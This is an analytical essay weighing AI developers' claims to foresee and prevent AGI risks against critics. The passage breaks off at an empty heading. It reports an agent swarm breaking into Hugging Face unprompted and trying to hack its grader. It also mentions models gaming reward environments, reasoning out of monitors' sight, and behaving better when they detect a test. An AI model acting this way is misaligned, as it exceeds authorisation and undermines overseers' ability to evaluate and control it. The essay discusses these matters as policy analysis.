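# Whether AI developers can foresee and prevent the dangers of AGI, and how far to trust inventors' predictions about society

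## What AI developers claim to foresee and prevent

A handful of companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Their leaders have told the public that AGI is near, that it could do enormous harm, and that careful developers can keep the harm small. They have also described roughly what life will look like afterwards. Their exact claims matter because they see the technology most closely and also have a great deal to gain from it.

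A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The three most prominent in this debate are OpenAI, led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei; and Google DeepMind, co-founded by Demis Hassabis. Elon Musk's SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta also train large models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative proposal from June 2026, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and only to companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

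AGI is a vague term, and both Altman and Amodei have complained about it. Altman called it "not a super-useful term" in 2025, according to Lockwood's year-by-year list of predictions. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can use a computer as a remote employee would, work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". TechRadar reported in 2026 that OpenAI had made it a goal to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. An assistant for every person and a country of geniuses under one owner would probably lead to quite different societies, so two developers who both predict life "after AGI" may be predicting different things.

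### From the extinction statement to the pacing plan

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not explain how AI could cause extinction or how to prevent it. Many academics who did not run AI companies also signed it.

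The essays of late 2024 were about AI's benefits. In "The Intelligence Age", published on 23 September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days (!)" and that "massive prosperity" would follow. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", published the next month, predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. Axios' *Shield your eyes*, a guide to the genre, scored Altman's essay five out of five on a "utopia meter" and Amodei's three.

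By January 2026 Amodei was writing mainly about the dangers of AI, but *The Adolescence of Technology* asked only for limited rules while evidence for stronger ones came in. In June, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with a government power to block unsafe models. He attributed the change to new evidence, above all from Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed the security world. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier developers then signed an open letter on pacing AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

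On 12 September 2026, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned in public, Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models, though nobody had asked them to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the day were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would be well spent. His plan has three steps:

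1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally awkward for competitors and would need government support.
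3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, gives the suggested starting point: agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic can take the first step alone, but the other two depend on its rivals and on governments, which would have to do most of the slowing.

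Altman agreed the same day, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He wrote that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said of the evaluators, "we will do the same". Musk replied "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and take in embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from improving itself in a fully closed loop, and would pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but in ten months his proposals had gone from limited rules to legal speed limits, while the dangers on his list stayed much the same.

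### Four separate claims

What AI developers say they can foresee and prevent amounts to at least four separate claims, and good evidence for one can be almost no evidence for another. Arguments about whether to trust the companies tend to treat them as a single claim.

Developers' best-grounded claim concerns what AI will be able to do. In June 2026, Amodei wrote of the years when most policymakers saw AI as another consumer product, "We could see clearly where the exponential was going." He was relying on scaling laws, the observation that models get predictably better at measurable cognitive skills as developers add computing power and training tasks. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document these laws, and the trend has held for more than a decade. In January he gave powerful AI "a decent chance" of arriving within one or two years and "a very strong chance" within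 the next few, provided the trend continued, which he called uncertain. Such conditions are easily lost. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reported a prediction that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, which is firmer than what Amodei wrote.

In January Amodei sorted the dangers of AI into five kinds: AI systems that pursue hostile aims of their own, misuse by people who want to destroy, misuse by people who want to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. In September he added that he feared a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could within 6 to 12 months take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not forecast that this would happen.

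Amodei's authority here rests partly on daily practice. He wrote in January that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often clean-sounding theories of AI behaviour turn out wrong. He was criticising pessimists who think catastrophe is inevitable, but if AI behaviour is that hard to predict from theory, builders have the same trouble when they reason about systems that don't exist yet. In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei admits that Anthropic, working from fixed lists of safety requirements in its own voluntary policies, had more than once found that some of the largest risks "weren't anticipated in our list at all".

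Claiming to prevent the harm is bolder than claiming to foresee it. In November 2026, Amodei wrote of the risks, "With the right choices, we can make them very small." His "we" is broad, since he says the risks depend on both the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Anthropic's claim for itself is narrower and goes back to its founding. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the company's early statement that safety research has to happen on frontier systems, which requires an institution that can work with large models and also puts safety first. Amodei also argues that a safety-minded leading company pulls its rivals towards safer practice, which he calls the "race to the top". He believes Anthropic's existence lowers the risk to the world.

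That comparison is incomplete, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still do worse than a public laboratory or a strong regulator would, and a world with Anthropic could be safer than one without it and still be very dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), who is sympathetic to slowing down, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the happy outcome more than he argues for it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on responsibly at full speed for much longer, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. (Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend.) So developers are claiming that they could prevent the dangers if they had time and the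 right rules. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

The last group of claims concerns post-AGI society, meaning work, politics and daily life once AGI exists, and is the furthest from computer science. Altman promised prosperity. Amodei imagined the defeat of most diseases, billions of people lifted out of poverty and a revival of liberal democracy, and later predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Anthropic (2026) gave a reason why developers might be qualified to make such forecasts in May, in the research agenda of the Anthropic Institute, its in-house group for studying AI's effects on the world. It argued that safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, and that "the same logic applies" to research on security, the economy and society. The company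 offers some evidence, for instance that it can observe how its own software engineers' work is changing. But an AI company is not typical of the economy, so generalizing from its engineers to other workers needs further argument.

The developers also hedge the most on this subject. In 2024 Amodei called his predictions guesses and himself an "informed amateur" in development economics, and he wanted a group of experts to write a better version. In June 2026 he wrote that it is up to society as a whole to work out how people will find meaning when machines do everything better. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in a Davos conversation released as a World Economic Forum podcast that "we would be in uncharted territory" after AGI.

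### Whether anyone says "uniquely"

Anthropic says the Anthropic Institute has "a unique vantage point" because it can draw on information that only the builders of frontier systems possess. Critics often describe developers as claiming that they alone can see the danger and stop it, and this is the closest any of them comes to saying so. Anthropic is claiming only special access to information, which the companies have partly because they decide how much to publish.

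Some outside commentators have read the essays as making a stronger claim for Anthropic. Quartz read the January essay as a pitch for Anthropic as "the only shop that's worrying out loud". The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said the September essay made the case for concentrating technological and economic power with Anthropic. Amodei's own statements mostly suggest the opposite. In 2024 he called it "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he named AI companies themselves as a source of risk and said they deserve scrutiny because they know the most about their models. By June he doubted that it was safe to leave AI entirely to companies or to governments. Anthropic also says that the industry alone should not govern the technology.

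Still, the critics' view has some basis. Amodei holds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that the race to the top works better when the careful company leads. Whether or not he uses the word "uniquely", anyone who accepts both claims and believes Anthropic is the careful company will want Anthropic to lead.

The developers have also said how far others should rely on them. "Society must have a say in how this technology is used," Amodei wrote in September. In the same essay he conceded that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. Amodei meant it as a reason to let outside evaluators in, but it is equally a reason to be careful with everything the company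 published before they arrived. When a Bloomberg reporter asked Altman around 2023 why people should trust him, given how much power he had, he answered, "You shouldn't". Marcus (2026) recalled the exchange in *Sam Altman says trust me*, when Altman was asking for trust again.

### Three views of the claims

People who trust AI developers think that those who work with the systems every day understand them best, and that having a careful company in the lead makes the whole field safer. They accept the developers' claims about capability, danger and prevention, and treat their predictions about society as useful, informed guesses.

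Others think the founders overstate their authority. These critics may partly accept the forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but they reject the founders' claims to be able to prevent harm and foresee what will happen to society. They disagree about how dangerous AI is. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere and that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but expects an industry that regulates itself to bend the rules in its own favor. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who like Karpf wants federal regulation, dismisses the idea that AI is a greater danger than nuclear war as "mere speculation".

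Supporters of the remaining view accept what AI developers say about AGI's capabilities and dangers, and for that reason think the companies should not make the decisions. They reject the developers' claim to be able to prevent those dangers, at least while the companies are racing one another, and they think the public should decide what society looks like after AGI.

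## The case for trusting the people who build AI

Developers can offer the public four reasons to trust them. They see new models, training results and accidents before anyone else. They recognised early how far AI would go. They have the models that safety researchers most need to study. And a careful company that joins the race may make its rivals more careful. Amodei has made versions of all four arguments, and other developers rely on some of them. All four have some merit, but they don't all support the same claims.

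### Private information

The argument from private information assumes that developers know important things about AI that outsiders don't, and that this knowledge bears on their claims. The first assumption is easy to defend, and OpenAI recently provided a good example.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". You show the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural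 logarithm. The average over many tokens is the loss, or log-perplexity.

OpenAI measured this on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so it gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, reached 0.761, or about 47%.

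Two days later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used the record to estimate how much faster loss was falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed more than six years to get from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to Astra's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

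Until Pachocki's post, outsiders had no such record to fit a line to. Anthropic had kept a similar record private until 4 December, when its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, goes through the data points. In August, Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. By November it had one at 0.225. Anthropic and OpenAI test on different data, so their losses can't be compared. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the November model scored 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. Anyone who judged AI by the products on sale in November was judging something weaker than what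 Anthropic's staff were using.

Developers also hear about accidents first. Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents than the attack on Hugging Face had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Inside information sometimes makes AI look less powerful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared popular extrapolations from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about how AI performs on real work inside the companies. Both estimate the length of the tasks AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a person would need. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If Naam is right, outsiders who relied on public benchmarks badly overestimated what AI could do at work, and people inside the companies had the data to correct them.

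So the companies do know more, but having the data first doesn't guarantee that they interpret it correctly. Outsiders started arguing about OpenAI's loss curve as soon as they could see it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the jump is explained by facts that are mostly public: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research came to fruition at once in a model it called Spud. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted the sample of test data was small. METR found no matching break in broader measures of capability. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, so benchmark scores can rise while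 loss hardly changes, and vice versa.

These disagreements matter because Amodei's case for a slowdown rests partly on recursive self-improvement. METR studied this at Anthropic using company data. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, found a similar doubling using only public benchmark scores. It also points out that OpenAI's models had sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause, and asks why large-scale training in reasoning shouldn't explain both cases. Anthropic's staff are probably in the best position to answer, since they know what their engineers and their models each did. But the public version of METR's study was heavily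 redacted, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so readers can't check the answer.

I think this argument applies only to predictions about capability. A loss curve is good evidence that models are getting better at predicting code, and some evidence that they are getting more capable in general. It isn't evidence about wages, elections or what people will do with their time. On the economy, Amodei concedes that governments have types of data that Anthropic lacks. Companies can also share what they know. Pachocki wrote that publishing would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. People will have to rely less on the developers' word as outsiders get more access of this kind.

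### Early recognition and scaling laws

Amodei's claim that the builders "could see clearly" where AI was going rests on scaling laws. A frontier model costs too much to train by trial and error, so a developer trains many small models first and measures how their loss depends on the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the amount of training text and the computing power. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* describes the result: on a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. In its simplest form the law is

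L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants that the developer fits to the small models. If b were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computing power would cut the loss by about 11%. The developer extends the line to the size it can afford and bets a year of computer time on the answer.

Scaling laws give developers real foresight, but only about how computing power affects loss. Amodei describes the laws more broadly, as predicting an exponential increase in "general cognitive capabilities". Predicting AI's effects on society would also require predicting abilities from loss and social effects from abilities, which scaling laws do not cover.

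Kaplan, who was also the lead author of the original 2020 paper on these laws, has given good reasons to be careful about the step from loss to abilities. After pretraining, developers put a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing things like solving problems and writing working code. This can make a model far more capable while its loss barely changes. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's best example, which uses OpenAI's own models:

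| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but was weaker than two of the others. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

Predicting which abilities will appear at which loss is harder still, and nobody has a formula for it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied to OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Pachocki can say in hindsight that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76. Overfeed.news reports that he also expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732, so if the faster rate of 2026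 held, the company would reach that range within about four months.

Still, the builders deserve some credit for continuing to trust the scaling trend when others doubted it. In January, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall". This was a reasonable reading at the time. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply. Someone inside the company would have been much better placed to tell whether pretraining had reached its limit or OpenAI had just failed to scale it up.

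But you didn't have to build frontier models to see the trend. Raschka, an independent researcher, says he insisted throughout 2025 that pretraining wasn't plateauing. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways to forecast how well AI agents would do on benchmarks, some of which needed only a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Epoch AI, an outside research group, found from benchmark scores that progress at the frontier had sped up by about 90% in April 2024. Amodei himself contrasts people who extrapolated with people who looked "only at what AI could do at the time". Most builders extrapolated, but so did plenty of outsiders. How accurate the developers' forecasts were is a separate matter, and judging it needs a proper record of hits and misses.

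Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview as proof that the builders were right. He wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and had shown beyond doubt that AI models were now tools of national strategic consequence. This is a good reply to people who had compared AI to the latest consumer app or to cryptocurrency.

The evidence that Anthropic foresaw the details is weaker. When Amodei recalls what was clear to the company in 2023 and 2024, he mentions biological weapons and autonomous misbehaviour, but he says the danger that became undeniable was hacking. He acknowledges that the exact form of the risks was unclear and that laws aimed at particular dangers might have missed the important ones, which is why Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois instead. Anthropic could not have predicted the hacking from the loss curve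 either. Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250, against 0.279 for Anthropic's main models of 2024 and early 2025. You could tell from those numbers that it predicted text better, but not that it would alarm the people who defend banks and power grids.

Builders are also good at predicting AI's capabilities because they help decide what gets built. When Amodei predicts that AI will become much more powerful, he is partly describing how Anthropic intends to spend its money. A company's plans are excellent evidence of what it will build, but much poorer evidence of how employers, voters and criminals will respond, since they have their own plans.

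### Research on capable models

Amodei argues that alignment research needs access to advanced models, because the failures that matter most, such as deceiving people, cheating on tests or attacking other computers, only appear in models capable of them. He wrote that trying to fix these problems in the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He called today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI can go wrong.

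This supports the developers' authority only if three things are true. First, the important failures don't appear in weaker models, or look too different there to be useful. Second, what researchers learn from today's models carries over to stronger ones. Third, researchers have to work at the company that builds the models, or at least depend on it for access.

The first of these is plausible, and a finding in Kaplan's post supports it. Anthropic gave four models of different sizes the same batch of later training, then ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. As 机器之心 reports, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be taking a test, and a model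 that detects a test may behave better because of it. An outsider with only small models could not have discovered the pattern or this problem with it.

Outsiders struggle to study AI at the scale of frontier models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025 and found that better data had improved pretraining efficiency twelvefold and better designs 3.7-fold. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the threshold in Anthropic's proposed law. Only a frontier developer can easily check whether the same ratio holds in a frontier model.

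I'm less sure that lessons from today's models will apply to future ones. If researchers could learn so little about today's models from those of 2023, they may learn little about the models of 2029 from today's. Amodei could reply that AI has now crossed a threshold where models can act as agents and deceive people, so their failures resemble the ones to come. That may be right, but nobody has shown it, and Amodei expects the next models to be very different.

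The bacteria comparison is also a problem for Anthropic's founding argument that safety research had to happen on frontier systems. If the models of 2023 were still that primitive, Anthropic got little of this benefit from its first few years at the frontier. Being there early might have been worthwhile as preparation for later, but that is a different argument, and anyone making it has to weigh the downside of speeding up AI development in the meantime.

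Developers with access to frontier models still disagree about whether pretraining or reinforcement learning is more dangerous. Pachocki suggests that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan thinks a limit on loss alone could make things worse, because companies would turn to smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic rewards), and a mistake in even one of them can teach a model to chase its score. OpenAI worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts there is evidence for this but still considers unlimited reinforcement learning the greater risk.

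A researcher needs access to a capable model but can study it without owning or selling it. Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to examine training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. If outsiders can do that, the argument supports keeping capable models available for study, but it doesn't show that the companies should decide what to study, how long to study it, or when the findings are good enough to justify training the next model.

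### Participation and the race to the top

The other three arguments are about what developers know. The argument from participation is about what they cause, and Amodei gave his fullest version of it in November. It goes roughly like this:

1. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one careful company that stays out won't stop it.
2. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends on how people build it, and a careful company can develop better safeguards and publish them for others to copy.
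3. Responsible practices attract talented staff and customers, so rivals have to match them.
4. By publishing detailed analyses of the risks, the company also helps the public to oversee the whole industry.
5. The total risk from AI is therefore lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

Amodei's most concrete example is recruiting. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He tells candidates who accept an offer, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a few candidates do this, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Good AI researchers are scarce, so a company that keeps losing them for the same reason has a motive to change even if its managers don't care about safety.

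Amodei also insists that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But the race to the top works better when the careful company leads, and he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought right. In November it delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

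OpenAI's contribution centers more on common rules. Mowshowitz reports that Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field could agree on common limits. Altman connected it to the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to set standards for safety. OpenAI is giving up some secrecy and asking its rivals to do the same. Google DeepMind has similarly contributed the internal figures that Naam used, though Mowshowitz wanted Google to publish its loss record too.

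What followed looks a lot like a race to the top with OpenAI in front. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent AI forecaster, thanked OpenAI for the data and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to follow. Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and said that he was "responding in kind". One episode can't show that the theory works in general, and we would need to examine rivals' safety records to judge whether it has changed how they behave on the things that matter most. But the episode suggests that any company that moves first can lead others to follow. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top can work even if a company isn't in the lead, though less powerfully.

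It is hard to tell whether Anthropic reduces the total risk from AI. It does if the risk it removes, by improving other companies' practices and taking staff and customers from less careful ones, is greater than the risk it adds with its own models and by speeding up everyone else. To compare the two, you would have to know what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would have done without Anthropic, including whether Google would have moved more slowly and whether the same researchers would have pushed for safety from inside OpenAI. Amodei says he thinks the track record validates the strategy, but that record only covers what happened in a world where Anthropic exists.

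Some practices also spread more easily than others. Publishing a loss curve gives up a little secrecy, while delaying a model may let competitors get ahead. Recruiting pressure should work best for practices that are easy to adopt, visible and popular with researchers, and worst for those that make a company fall behind. Amodei seems to agree, since he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and now wants legal speed limits, which would also bind companies that didn't change when they lost candidates.

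## The case that founders overstate their authority

Critics of the AI founders complain that journalists and politicians treat people who know how to build AI as if they also knew what AI will do to the world. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball asked why the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, had set off a political panic. Coxon had posted that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The press covered both of them extensively, but hardly anyone asked how they could know. The assumption, Ball wrote, was that "since these are the people making the technology, surely they know best."

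Ball thinks the public has learned to react this way over many years. Silicon Valley has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and people already knew plenty of stories about intelligent machines. Politicians and journalists have little practice questioning scientists, so the industry gets to decide what the debate is about. On this view, anyone who argues over whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 10% has accepted the industry's framing.

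Another article from the month before, Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), goes further, claiming in its summary line that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. This is probably wrong about AI's capabilities, since staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could see loss curves that outsiders had to guess at. It is more plausible about society, where insiders have a much smaller advantage in data and still have a stake in the answer.

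Ball also claims that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. The founders made the story more famous, but his own history of the idea suggests they didn't invent it. That history includes people who never ran an AI company: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*; the physicist Stephen Hawking, who gave warnings about AI; and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a nonprofit research institute and wrote a 2025 book.

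Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who has lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". No university awards a degree in the social effects of AGI, so people become authorities on it when editors book them and politicians invite them. Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that media coverage of the debate leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

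The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI makes it harder for the people affected by AI to have a say in how it is used. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI on patients, and parents' groups have fought over facial recognition in classrooms. Talk of AGI presents a great transformation as something that will happen to workers, although they know a lot about how their own jobs could change. The institute also gives an example from science in which skill with AI tools didn't replace knowledge of chemistry. Researchers reported in *Nature* that an automated, AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, but two materials chemists soon objected that the paper had overlooked systematic errors.

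### Questions that computer science can't settle

Critics have to explain why people defer to builders and also show that the disputed questions lie outside the builders' field. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) try to show this about the question of whether AGI will transform society at all, leaving aside whether the change would be good or bad. They start with the extinction statement of May 2023. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed global rules for AI, on the grounds that the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it". He treated the statement as the scientific consensus, although AI experts disagreed with each other.

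Fisher and Severini divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who don't. Each camp has a strong and a weak version. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and, in their reading, Altman think the transformation is certain, while Bostrom thinks it is only likely. Some skeptics make their own long-range forecasts and expect slower change, while others, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, distrust any forecast beyond about ten years. Everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions, and Fisher and Severini argue that science can't prove any of the answers.

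One question is whether a machine can be intelligent, and how anyone would know. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn argued that intelligence might depend on biology. Even if it doesn't, there is no agreed test for it. An intelligent being seems to know which facts matter in a situation without working through an endless list of rules. Philosophers call the difficulty of getting a machine to do this the frame problem. But this question matters least for the founders' warnings, because Amodei defines powerful AI by what it can do, and a system that shuts down a power grid does the same damage whether or not it understands its actions.

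Forecasters also have to decide how much of history they can extrapolate from. Kurzweil goes back to the Big Bang. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks a new and steeper curve always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks progress as a whole will level off too. They rely on much of the same data, so it can't show which of them is right, and both methods have failed before. Starting from the growth of coal mining, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, though he said the forecast was only notional. Internet use in the United States is now about 92%.

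The remaining question is whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or slow down. Fisher and Severini describe a race between innovations (I) and the bottlenecks (B) that hold them back:

- B > I: stagnation
- B = I: steady progress
- B < I: a runaway acceleration, or "singularity"

Skeptics cite economists who estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, the world has to increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year to keep progress at the same pace. A country of geniuses in a datacenter could easily supply that much extra effort, but it wouldn't help if progress were limited by something that more thinking can't speed up, such as the time it takes to see whether a drug works in patients. Someone who runs clinical trials may know more about such bottlenecks than someone who trains models.

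Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. If each answer had an 80% chance of being favourable, and the three were independent, the chance that all of them would be is about 51%. The burden is heavier for Kurzweil than for Amodei, whose forecast of powerful AI depends on the scaling trend holding for a few more years, not on a law of history. Fisher and Severini concede that whether AI can keep scaling is a highly technical question on which the public has good reason to defer to experts, but they reject the builders' authority on how capable machines would change society.

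For that step they want philosophers of history and technology, epistemologists and political theorists to join the debate. They don't aim to discredit the transformationalists, and they blame universities for dismissing questions about long-run technological change, which left others to answer them without academic scrutiny. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the hidden assumptions behind claims of existential risk, and they similarly want to shift attention from the worst possible outcome to how society actually uses AI. The weakness of both proposals is that a philosopher can show that a forecast rests on an unproven assumption without having a better forecast.

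### Four rhetorical moves

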